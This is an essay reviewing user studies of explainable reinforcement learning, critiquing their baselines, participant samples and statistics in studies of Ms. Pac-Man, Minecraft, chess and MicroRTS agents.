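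ReShap's decision tree uses 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from each image of Ms. Pac-Man. Participants received values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615" and "Feature 4 = 2007.798" and followed the tree's if-then rules to an action. This requires comparing numbers but no knowledge of the game, so a perfect score would show that people can follow the rules, not that they know why the agent chose that action. Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation.

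It is also unclear which tree the participants used. The tree published with the study first checks feature 13, but the four questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The questions probably came from another version of the tree.

The trust scale ran from 1, "I would not rely on this model's decisions at all", to 5, for full reliance on the tree. The four questions gave participants no information about whether the tree's decisions were good. The description of the method also includes a comparison in which participants watch clips of the original agent and the simplified one and rate their trust in each. That would have given them something to judge, but Qian and colleagues mention only the single rating in their account of the study they ran. Their conclusion that ReShap preserves "human comprehensibility and trust" therefore has little support.

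Giving participants a fault to find would be an easy way to improve the task. Researchers could change one rule in the tree so that the agent runs into ghosts, then measure whether participants find that rule. If nobody can because "feature 13" means nothing to them, that would be worth knowing before an engineer tries to use the tree.

### Why researchers should keep ratings

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to keep collecting ratings alongside performance, partly because people have to be willing to use an explanation. The reward forecast helped a little in the Ms. Pac-Man study, but participants found it the hardest to understand, and a developer with a choice of tools would probably stop using it. Towers and colleagues point out that it is the most technical of the four explanations, since readers need to know what a reward is. Low ratings for an explanation that works reasonably well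 are a reason to redesign it, and researchers who measured only accuracy would not know where to start.

Researchers also need to ask how confident people are to find out whether that confidence is warranted. With saliency maps, participants' accuracy was only 22.5%, yet they were sure of nearly half their answers. An explanation that left them equally ignorant but aware of it would do less harm. Gyevnar and Towers warn that strong false beliefs can leave people worse off than if they had seen no explanation. Researchers have to ask about confidence after each answer, as Towers and colleagues did, because a single rating at the end can't show which answers people were wrongly sure of.

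Ratings need as much care as any other measure, because small changes in wording or a different mix of participants may shift the answers. Many XRL teams adapt the scales by Hoffman and colleagues, and Gyevnar and Towers complain that these teams often do so without a grounding in survey design.

Ratings are also only an indirect measure of whether people will use an explanation. A more direct measure is whether they look at it when they don't have to. Huber and colleagues recorded whether participants looked at the counterfactual images, but used this only to decide whom to exclude. Reporting it for every participant would require no new data and would show how many people ignored the explanations even though they were paid to read them.

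## Comparison groups that differ in more than the explanation

User studies test an explanation by comparing people who saw it with people who saw something else. If the comparison group had less to read, less time with the agent or a worse tool, it may score lower regardless of what the explanation contained. A *matched baseline*, which differs from the tested condition only in the explanation, avoids this problem. Some of the most striking results in explainable reinforcement learning come from studies without a matched baseline.

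### Five comparisons

Suppose researchers want to test a one-sentence explanation that the soldier in the villager game goes north because another skeleton is about to reach the villager. They could compare the people who read it with any of the following groups.

| Compared with | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The clip alone | Does adding the explanation, and everything that comes with it, change anything? |
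| A placebic explanation | "He goes north because that is his best move" | Does the content matter, or only having a reason to read? |
| The same information in another form | The same reason as a diagram | Does the form matter? |
| A rival method | A saliency map | Which of the two should a developer use? |
| Chance | Guessing among the answer options | Do people know anything about the agent? |

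Comparing an explanation with no explanation measures the combined effect of the reason given and everything that comes with it, including the extra seconds people spend on the moment being explained and their impression that the system is trying to help. That is enough for a developer deciding whether to switch the feature on, but not for a researcher who claims that people learned from the reason itself.

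An explanation can also outperform another and still be useless. *RACCER* (2023) compared its counterfactual explanations with those of GANterfactual-RL, and participants who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time. The comparison helps a developer choose between the two methods, but the study would need a group without counterfactuals to show whether 76% is better than people achieve by only watching the agent.

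Chance is an easy baseline to use, but people do not guess evenly. In the Ms. Pac-Man goal study, for example, they tended to pick "survive". Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation condition in every study to show whether people without help are close to random or biased in certain cases. They add that this condition could include a plain description of the agent's next action, such as "the soldier goes north". It would show what people can do when they know the action but not how the agent decides. They also note that people often offer explanations that others would call descriptions.

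### What comes along with an explanation

Towers and colleagues included such a description, and people did far better with the clips of similar situations. But the clips also let them watch more of the agent's play. A comparison with random clips of the same length would show how much of the gain came from choosing similar situations and how much came from just watching the agent.

In *State2Explanation*, the study of Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, the group without explanations played the same games and watched the same agent as the other groups, so gains from practice or from watching good play should be about the same in every group.

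Another way to build a fair baseline is to remove only the part of the new method being tested. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* did this in the study where people predicted whether an agent would go up or down. Its baseline used the same simulator as the new method but left out the influence predictors. This is a harder test than a comparison with no explanation, and the new explanations were not significantly better than the baseline.

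An unmatched control group can also hide a benefit. In Fernandes and Sardinha's Overcooked study, players without explanations scored higher on average than players with them, though the difference could be due to chance. Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant differences in mental load, and suspect that the explanatory messages interfered with smooth coordination. The messages both informed and interrupted players, and comparing these players with a group that received no messages cannot separate the two effects. Researchers could measure the effect of the interruption by sending another group equally long but uninformative messages at the same moments.

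People may also try harder, or give kinder ratings, because they believe a clever system is helping them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment to test this. Researchers told participants that a system adapted the difficulty of a task, although the difficulty never changed, and measured expectations, ratings and performance. An XRL team can reduce the problem by describing every condition to participants in the same words.

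A weak baseline creates the opposite error, making an explanation look more helpful than it is. In their study of teams of agents, Boggess and colleagues compared their summaries with side-by-side graphs, each highlighting one agent's most likely sequence of tasks. They acknowledge that these graphs may mislead, because what each agent is most likely to do on its own may not be what the team is most likely to do together. The questions were about team coordination, so people may have scored higher with the summaries partly because the graphs suggested wrong answers. Highlighting the team's most likely joint behaviour in the graphs would have made the comparison fairer.

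### Eight experts and a causal graph

The expert study in *CausalXRL* shows how hard it can be to say what caused a result when several things change at once. Zhang and colleagues tested their method in MicroRTS, a strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid in which two teams gather resources, produce units and destroy each other. The method learns from recorded games how the number of one kind of unit affects the number of another, and draws the links as a graph. A "global" graph covers all the games, while a "local" graph describes one moment and gives each arrow a strength. For example, a local graph might show that more barracks lead to more ranged units, which reduce the enemy's heavy units.

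The eight participants, all experienced strategy-game players, watched a clip, wrote down the dependencies they noticed and compared them with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps after a given moment, with different questions in each of two conditions. In one condition, they had the local causal graph but could not look at earlier states. In the other, they had no local graph but could look at earlier states and at SHAP values, which score how much each feature of the state contributed to the agent's decision.

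All eight answers were correct with the local graph and four of eight without it. However, the graph replaced both the SHAP values and the chance to look back at earlier states. Seeing earlier states should help an expert work out what each side is building towards, so removing them would make the graph's advantage more impressive. The SHAP values may have made the control task harder if people spent their time on scores that had little to do with the question, which would make the advantage less impressive. The study does not show how large either effect was. It is also unclear whether the control condition included SHAP values. The appendix lists only the current and earlier states, but one participant compared the graph favourably with SHAP, which suggests that the values were shown.

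The questions also suited the graph better than SHAP values. One published example was which type of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The local graph has arrows between unit types, with their strengths, so a participant could look for the strongest arrow leading from the enemy's heavy units. SHAP values explain an action, not how one unit type affects another. Participants with the graph may have been reading off the answer rather than showing that they understood the agent.

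Everyone had learned the basics of causality and studied a global graph before the test, which may have raised scores in both conditions. The two published questions have eight and six answer options, so a guess would be right about one time in eight or one in six. At those odds, four correct answers out of eight would happen by luck at most about 3% of the time, so the experts evidently understood a good deal without the local graph.

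In any case, the sample is too small to settle much. If the 16 answers are treated as independent, the probability that chance would split the 12 correct ones this unevenly between two sets of eight is 2 × 495/12,870, or about 0.077 (two-sided Fisher's exact test). But the same eight people answered in both conditions, so the answers are not independent. If each person gave one answer per condition, four were right only with the graph and nobody was right only without it. The probability that four such differences would all favor the same condition by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125.

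Zhang and colleagues call the result exploratory and suggestive. They explain in a footnote that, because they had so few participants, they designed the study to illustrate trends in behaviour, not to make statistically powered comparisons.

Participants rated CausalXRL's local graphs 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability, but the study reports ratings only for these graphs. In Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man study, the control group also gave fairly good ratings, although it saw no counterfactual images. Without ratings of the SHAP values from the same eight people, the 4.63 could be due to the graph, the game or politeness towards the researcher on the video call.

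### Explanations without content

Two studies from 2025 used placebic explanations to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply having one. Neither involved reinforcement learning. In both, researchers wrote the explanations, and participants were learning a task rather than trying to understand an agent.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught Amazon Mechanical Turk participants two chess tactics with up to ten practice puzzles, then tested them on five puzzles without guidance. During practice, everyone who made a wrong move saw the computer's recommended move. One group saw only this move, which Gyevnar and Towers would call a plain description. A second group also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group also read an "actionable" explanation that named the tactic,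 for example a pawn attacking the king and rook at once.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people recruited through Prolific, 63 per group, chose the best age for invented individuals and couples to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. After ten practice scenarios with feedback, they did ten more without explanations and earned a bonus that shrank by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error. Placebic explanations restated that the chosen age would bring the most money. Actionable explanations gave a usable rule, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

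| Measure | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, practice score (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess, test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension, average test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations beat placebic ones in both tests (p = 0.024 in chess and 0.0025 for pension errors), but they did not significantly beat no explanation in either (p = 0.073 for pension errors). The paper's opening summary says that the actionable group significantly outperformed both others on objective measures, but the bonus was the only such measure on which it significantly outperformed the group without explanations (p = 0.036).

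The placebic groups did worst in both tests, which made them easier to beat. In the pension study, errors were 0.53 years larger with placebic explanations than with actionable ones, and 0.18 years larger than with no explanation. The 0.18-year difference was probably chance, and Shymanski and colleagues showed with an equivalence test that the errors of the placebic and no-explanation groups differed by less than half a year. Still, a team that had used only a placebic baseline would have overstated how much its explanations helped compared with giving none.

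The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of no effect. The p-value of 0.073 includes a correction for comparing three pairs of groups, and a test of those two groups alone would have given about 0.03. The estimated benefit is about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly less than a study with 63 people per group can reliably detect. The actionable explanations most likely helped a little.

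The chess study adds a problem of its own. Whenever an explanation appeared, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment, so people without explanations could play on sooner. The score counts time as well as mistakes:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × seconds)

A person who solves a two-move puzzle in 30 seconds scores 0.129, and one who takes 40 seconds scores 0.112. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the actionable group and the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations may have annoyed people, which could account for the lack of differences. Annoyance may have lowered satisfaction, but it is a poor explanation for the test scores. The explanations blurred the screen during practice, when the group without them had the lowest scores, and the test had none.

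The hypothesis in both papers was that even empty explanations would satisfy people more than no explanation, but neither study found this. In the chess study, satisfaction with the practice and with the agent hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.50 and 0.85). In the pension study, satisfaction with the agent was equivalent for placebic and actionable explanations, within half a point on a 7-point scale. Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly, but equivalence was not established either. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (r = −0.39), regardless of what they had read, so they may have been rating their own performance.

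### Which clips to compare

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compared its summaries of a Pac-Man agent with two carefully matched baselines. Every summary had five clips of 40 game steps each and hid the score. HIGHLIGHTS chose clips around the most important moments. The "First" baseline took the first clips of the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched until she ran out of time, and the "Random" baseline picked clips at random. The conditions therefore differed only in the choice of clips.

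The team trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose which agent should play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better one. Everyone used all three kinds of summary.

The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with First clips, but only 2.38 times as high as with Random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with Random clips, a ratio of 2.38 would mean about 78% with HIGHLIGHTS. The printed p-value for the comparison with Random clips is 0.001, while the test statistic gives about 0.008, but the result is significant either way.

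The ratio of 12.09 is so large partly because First clips, which showed only the opening of the game, misled people. The best agent took more risks early on, and viewers of these clips sometimes concluded that it would soon die. At that ratio, First clips could match a coin toss only if people were right 92% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. A team that had used only this baseline would have reported a very large effect, mostly because of a bad choice of control clips. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and in that first experiment HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than them for only one of the three pairs of agents.

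Amir and Amir then ran a second experiment with 48 people, replacing First with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids clips that look alike. HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips (odds ratio 3.06). HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair of agents (odds ratio 4.2, p = 0.007) but not significantly on the other two pairs. Because Amir and Amir repeated the comparison with random clips on new people, this is some of the better evidence for any XRL method.

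Later studies used HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline for other methods, and it may be a weak one for some tasks. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately. Two agents will often find the same moments important, and if they act alike in those moments, their summaries may look the same even though one plays much better overall. Amir and Amir had suggested that clips of moments where two agents act differently might work better for comparing them. A new method that beats HIGHLIGHTS at telling agents apart may therefore do so because HIGHLIGHTS doesn't select clips that show how agents differ.

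*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared plain-text summaries of agents with videos made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Its method turns records of an agent's play into sentences, and a language model then summarises the patterns. The agents searched a small grid for a key to unlock a door. One could see far ahead, one could see only nearby tiles, and one moved at random. The 192 participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video of it, in either order. When asked which summary was better for understanding the agent, 75.5% chose the text.

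In a second task, each person saw either text or video summaries and picked the matching agent from three short videos. People did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and the difference between the two was not significant on any of the three questions (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). According to the paper's abstract, the text summaries "match or surpass" the videos in this task. But the odds ratios (0.58, 0.76 and 1.39) do not consistently favor one kind of summary, and with roughly 96 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

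The large preference for text may partly reflect the set-up. Participants had just watched the agent for two minutes, so another video repeated what they knew, while a text gave them something new. Some said they liked having the agent's behaviour interpreted for them. That could be a real advantage of the method, or people might like any confident paragraph. A placebic summary would help to tell these apart. It could say in a few fluent sentences that the agent looks for the key, picks it up and tries to open the door, which is true of the task, without describing how this agent differs from the others.

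### Isolating the content

When two features of a study might both affect the results, researchers can test every combination of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) did this in a study of people who taught a robot their preferences by answering its questions. It tested a new method meant to choose better questions and a short explanation of what the robot needed to learn. Every participant used the old and new questions, each with and without the explanation, while everything else stayed the same. This design let the researchers estimate the effect of the explanation separately from that of the questions.

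The same design would test whether the slider explains CausalXRL's result. Two conditions would show the local graph and two the SHAP values, and one of each pair would include a slider for looking back at earlier states. If the graph helped both with and without the slider, the SHAP group's lack of one could no longer explain the result. Zhang and colleagues already have an interface with the graph and the slider, so they would mainly need to switch the two on and off separately and recruit more people.

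Researchers need at least three groups to isolate the effect of an explanation's content. In the villager game, all three would watch the same clips of the soldier for the same time and read what he does next. One group would read nothing more. Another would also read a placebic reason, that going north is his best move. The third would instead read the real reason, that a skeleton is about to reach the villager, in a sentence of about the same length and in the same place on the screen. The researchers would then remove the text and ask every group about new situations, such as whether the soldier would attack if the villager were safe behind a wall.

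A placebic version is harder to make for a picture. A saliency map taken from another moment would look right, but it might highlight the wrong skeleton and mislead people. Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading or false explanations unsuitable as baselines for this reason. A map that highlights only the soldier would be safer, since viewers already know that he matters.

The difference between the real-reason and placebic groups measures the effect of the explanation's content, and the difference between the placebic and action-only groups measures the effect of having any reason to read. If people do equally well with either reason and better than with the action alone, a stock sentence could replace the method's explanations. The team should find that out before building an interface around them.

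## Who takes part: novices, gamers and experts

A matched baseline shows how an explanation affected the people in a study, but the explanation may affect other people differently. In a Minecraft experiment, explanations helped slower players finish a task sooner but delayed faster ones. Most XRL teams test online workers or students, even when the explanations are meant for developers or operators.

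### Who joins the studies, and who would use the explanations

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) distinguish developers, who want to know why their agent is failing, from end users, who want to know whether to trust it, and regulators, who want someone to be accountable for it. They argue that each group needs its own standard for a good explanation. They cite a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that the main users of explanations in deployed AI systems were machine learning engineers debugging their models.

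Few participants in XRL studies are engineers. Many are paid online workers, as in the StarCraft II study, or people recruited through universities, as in the Overcooked study. Some teams recruit colleagues, as the DQNViz team did. The reviews of XRL user studies do not count participants by type, so the exact mix is unknown.

Online participants are a good choice when explanations are meant for people who are not AI experts, as in the study by Singh and colleagues, whose 70 participants were 19 to 73 years old and 53% women. In the Ms. Pac-Man goal study, the participants were a poorer match for the people they stood in for. Towers and colleagues present goal identification as a simulation of how practitioners debug agents, but they recruited members of the public with at least a school-leaving qualification.

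They also accepted only people in Britain and North America whose first language was English. That makes sense for a survey with written explanations, but such restrictions are common enough to narrow the evidence. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) examined over 200 user studies of explainable AI in general. Most showed no awareness that people's preferences for explanations may vary between cultures, lacked diverse samples, and generalised their results to untested populations. More than 30 literature reviews also did not mention the narrow sampling.

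The paper uses psychological research to argue that popular explanation methods probably suit people from individualist, mostly Western cultures better than people from other cultures. This is a reason to test the methods in other cultures, but it does not show that a saliency map or a policy summary works differently in another country.

### A Minecraft helper for slow and fast builders

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that an explanation's value depends on who receives it. In the study, a person and a computer-controlled helper work together on a house made of 89 objects in a version of Minecraft. The helper gathers wood and stone and makes tools, but only the person can build. The helper uses one small decision tree to choose its next job and another to guess what the person is doing.

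The researchers compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation. One was a short status message naming the helper's current job, such as "Mine Andesite Stone". The other displayed the decision tree and highlighted the branch the helper was following.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each of the three conditions. Every two minutes, the program interrupted them with questions about what was happening, how the helper made decisions and what it would do next. Both kinds of explanation improved answers about how the helper made decisions, the tree more than the status message. Only the tree significantly improved predictions. Neither improved answers about what was happening, which people could see for themselves.

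The questions favoured the tree. One asked whether the helper considered the amount of wood in the chest, which people could answer by remembering the tree.

The second experiment measured how long 30 people, aged 18 to 23, took to build the house. All of them had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They built the house once alone and then three times with the helper, once in each condition, in random order. They believed they were playing with three different agents, but the helper always followed the same program. Half saw explanations of both the helper's decisions and its guesses about the player, and the other half saw explanations of its decisions only.

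After the experiment, Paleja and colleagues noticed that the times for building alone fell into two clusters. They called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The novices finished significantly sooner with the status message than with either the tree or no explanation. The experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower when they also saw the helper's guesses about them. The paper reports these results only as p < 0.05, but its test statistics give p-values of about 0.02 for the novice results and about 0.04 for each of the two expert results.

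Experts and novices gave similar ratings. Together, they rated the helper with the tree as a better teammate, closer to them and more intelligent than the helper without explanations. The tree was popular even though it did not significantly help novices and was one of the two displays that slowed experts. The paper also concludes that all users found the helper with the tree more trustworthy, but this difference was significant only among the 15 people who did not see its guesses.

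Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a cooperative helper, so reading explanations took more attention than it was worth. They suspect that the tree overloaded the novices. A standard questionnaire showed no significant differences in workload between the conditions, but with 30 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. Their explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

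The results need repeating with larger groups. Participants built alone before they saw any explanations, so the explanations cannot have affected who counted as an expert. However, the researchers decided to split the group after collecting the data, which gave them more chances to find a significant result. A within-subjects comparison of 13 people can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, so the study probably overestimates the novices' gain. Practice may also have affected the results, because 13 people cannot be spread evenly across the six possible orders of three conditions. If novices improved quickly and more of them got the status message late, the message would look more helpful than it was.

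### How opposite effects can cancel out

When an explanation helps some people and hinders others, the average can hide both effects. Suppose 15 novices and 15 experts build a house with and without explanations. If the explanations speed up one group by as much as they slow down the other, the average time for all 30 people stays the same.

| Group | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
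|---|---|---|---|
| 15 novices | 20 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 minutes faster |
| 15 experts | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 minutes slower |
| All 30 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | None |

A team that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the explanations had no effect. A larger sample with the same mix of participants would only give a more precise estimate of zero.

The result also depends on where the team recruits. Explanations would save a minute on average with 20 novices and 10 experts, but add a minute with 10 novices and 20 experts. Two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation. The mix of players may have affected the Overcooked study, since Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant effect on performance and mention their participants' high familiarity with games as context for that result.

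To find such differences, researchers should measure skill before the experiment and plan to test whether the effect changes with it. If an explanation helps novices by 0.5 standard deviations and has no effect on experts, and half of the participants are novices, a two-group study needs about 250 people per group to show that the effects differ. That is about four times as many as it would need to detect a gain of 0.5 standard deviations for everyone, because each effect is estimated from half the people and the uncertainties of both estimates add up. A within-subjects design like Paleja and colleagues' needs fewer people, but 30 is still a small sample.

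### Three things "expert" can mean

Researchers use the word "expert" for people with different kinds of knowledge. An expert may be good at the game, understand machine learning or know the particular agent well, and each kind of knowledge helps people understand different explanations.

In the villager game, a good player would see at once that a skeleton is about to reach the villager, so highlighting the skeleton might be enough to explain why the soldier goes north. A machine learning engineer who has never played the game might miss the danger, but could read a bar chart of expected returns and suspect a badly chosen reward. Someone who has watched this soldier for weeks might know that he often gets stuck at bridges, which neither of the others could guess.

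Most "experts" in XRL studies have only one of these kinds of knowledge. In the Minecraft study, the experts were fast builders. The eight experts in the CausalXRL study by Zhang and colleagues had played strategy games for over 1,000 hours on average, but learned the rules of MicroRTS during the session. The DQNViz testers were deep-learning specialists.

Knowledge of the agent is the hardest kind to study, because it takes time to build up and most experiments last an hour or two. The Minecraft players had three sessions with the same helper but thought it was a different one each time, so they had little reason to apply what they had learned. A person who works with a robot every day may need explanations in the first week but find them a nuisance by the second month.

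### Chess players and a saliency map

Chess is useful for studying skilled people because Elo ratings measure players' strength on a common scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points in their games. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) gave 15 puzzles to 40 strong amateurs rated 1600 to 2000.

The explanations were saliency maps of moves by Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any of the players. The team's method, SARFA, removes each piece in turn and recalculates the value of every move. It converts these values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how far the chosen move's share drops (Δp). It also calculates K, a number from 0 to 1 that is high if the other moves keep their values relative to one another. The piece's score is 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is high only if both are high. A queen that improves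 every move therefore gets a low score unless it matters for the chosen move in particular.

The players saw each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| What players saw | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA map | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Map by Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Map by Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

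The SARFA maps raised the success rate by 16 percentage points over no map, while the older maps seem to have lowered it. But according to the text, maps made with Iyer and colleagues' method were marginally better than no map, so either the text or the table is wrong.

The paper gives no significance test for these results. If the 600 answers were independent and split evenly among the four versions, the gain from SARFA would have a p-value of about 0.004. But it is unclear from the paper whether every player saw all four versions. If ten different players saw each version, a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same player would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

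Even if the gain is real, participants were solving puzzles, which is a different task from understanding an agent. Stockfish's move was presumably the solution to each puzzle, so the map worked as a hint. The study also had no beginners or masters, so it cannot show whether the benefit depends on skill.

Towers and colleagues used the same SARFA method in the Ms. Pac-Man study, where participants did no better than guessing with it. Skill and task could explain equally well why SARFA helped only the chess players, since they had to find a good move, while the Pac-Man participants had to work out a goal.

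### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) worked with much stronger players in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They asked whether people could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for "concepts", patterns of activity linked to a plan over several moves, and kept those that they could teach to another AI system and that contained information missing from human games.

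Four grandmasters took part, three with Elo ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. They first solved four puzzles illustrating each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before* | After* |
|---|---|---|
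| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

*Worked out from the percentages and numbers of puzzles.

The four players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and one player accounted for five of the eleven extra correct answers. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

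The study had no control group, and the grandmasters were given different puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. Giving half of the players the two sets in reverse order would have dealt with this problem. The grandmasters may also have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as its tendency to give up material for space, rather than particular concepts. Showing some players calculations for unrelated concepts before the second test would have controlled for this.

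The players' comments are stronger evidence than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained why the weakness mattered and how to exploit it. He solved none of four puzzles on that concept before seeing the calculations and two of four afterwards. The scores may understate what the players learned, since in the second test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

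The AlphaZero study shows that some of the best players in the world can understand some of AlphaZero's plans. It does not show how much the method teaches, or whether weaker players could use it. The explanations were sequences of chess moves, which are useless to anyone who cannot follow them. A test on online workers would almost certainly have found no benefit, and would have revealed nothing about the explanations' value to strong players.

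### Developers looking for faults

Working developers of reinforcement learning agents appear much less often in user studies, even though debugging is one of the field's main goals. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), a recent attempt to get closer to this group, presents a system that lets people search for clips of an agent's behaviour. A user might ask for clips of a simulated car that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, watch them, and then narrow the search to those in which it stays behind another car.

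The team tested whether laypeople could understand and write queries. In a separate study, 13 graduate students with some knowledge of AI studied the simulated driver and did better with the search tool than with a fixed policy summary. Because the two groups did different tasks, the studies cannot show whether knowledge of AI affected debugging.

Non-experts can find some planted faults. In the Space Invaders study, one agent ignored its own cannon, and Rachum and colleagues report that counterfactual images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flawed agent from 57% to 90%. ACTER's explanations did not help non-experts diagnose car crashes, perhaps because that task takes more background knowledge. Developers might have done better on it, but nobody tested them.

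Rachum and colleagues instead propose replacing the developer with a language model that writes code. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, would give the model a deliberately broken agent and an XRL method, which it could use as often as it likes within a budget. The benchmark would then score the method by how well the repaired agent performs. One fault sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a game with treasures worth 10 points and 1 point. At 0.3, a large treasure two steps further away than a small one is worth only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 times as much, so the agent chooses the small one.

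The design includes a model that works without any XRL method, which would show whether the explanations help at all. The paper presents no results yet. Rachum and colleagues accept that methods that help a language model may not help a person, and they plan to compare the two. They also argue that coding models increasingly do this kind of work, which would make them real users of explanations. That may be true for debugging, but it leaves out operators, doctors and passengers. A language model may also get more from a written report than from a video that a person would understand at a glance.

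### When participants' backgrounds seem not to matter

Towers and colleagues concluded that no characteristic they tested predicted people's accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Their linear regression used age, gender, education, and knowledge of AI and the game, and explained 22% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.221).

The meaning of the 22% depends on how many variables the regression used, which the paper does not state. Even if none of the variables mattered, a regression on 100 people with k variables would have an average R² of k/99. With five variables, that average is about 5%, so 22% would be strong evidence that something about the participants mattered. With 20 variables, which the researchers could have reached by coding each age band and level of education separately, the average would be about 20%.

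The survey also did not distinguish well between people of different ability. Each person answered 16 questions, and scores ranged from one to nine correct. Luck alone would have spread the scores of 100 equally able people from about one to about ten, so there may have been almost no stable differences for people's backgrounds to predict. People who took longer tended to be more accurate (r = 0.325), so attention may have mattered more than prior knowledge.

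The regression also predicted accuracy across all four explanations combined. Knowing about rewards could help someone understand the reward forecast but not the video clips, and combining the scores would dilute that advantage. The Minecraft study instead tested whether explanations changed the performance of experts and novices in different ways, so the two results are compatible.

A survey of the English-speaking public can show that ordinary differences in background matter little for this task, but it probably includes too few RL developers to show how they would do. Towers and colleagues have published their agents, explanations and survey results, so another team could ask a group of developers the same questions and compare their answers with those of the original 100 participants.

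## What explains the null and contradictory results

In a study by Puri and colleagues, saliency maps from a method called SARFA helped chess players solve more puzzles. But when Towers and colleagues showed people SARFA maps of Ms. Pac-Man agents, the participants identified the agents' goals no more often than they would have by guessing. XRL studies have produced conflicting results like these for several kinds of explanation, and there are four main possible reasons: the studies may have too few participants, their tasks may be so different that the results don't conflict, some explanations may not help people at all, and researchers may publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. Differences between tasks explain the most. Small samples explain some of the null results, but for at least one use of saliency maps the lack of benefit looks real.

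### The studies that disagree

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an early study of saliency maps, found a clear benefit. In it, 31 students watched videos of two agents playing Breakout. One agent had learned to rely on "hint" pixels, a patch of green dots, and the other played normally. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps, and 58% of them picked the normal agent as the one with the more robust strategy. Participants generally said they had switched to it after seeing that the other agent attended to the dots. Everyone watched the plain videos first, so seeing the videos a second time may have caused part of the change.

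Iyer and colleagues got a null result in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018). People predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from plain screenshots and from maps that marked whole objects, although accuracy varied widely between questions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) added saliency maps to policy summaries, but according to *GANterfactual-RL*, this did not improve people's understanding of the agents' strategies.

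*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward decomposition in the same experiment. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four map quadrants at each of 14 decision points. The 124 participants were university students who had never taken an AI course. At each point, they predicted the agent's target and then saw its choice, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

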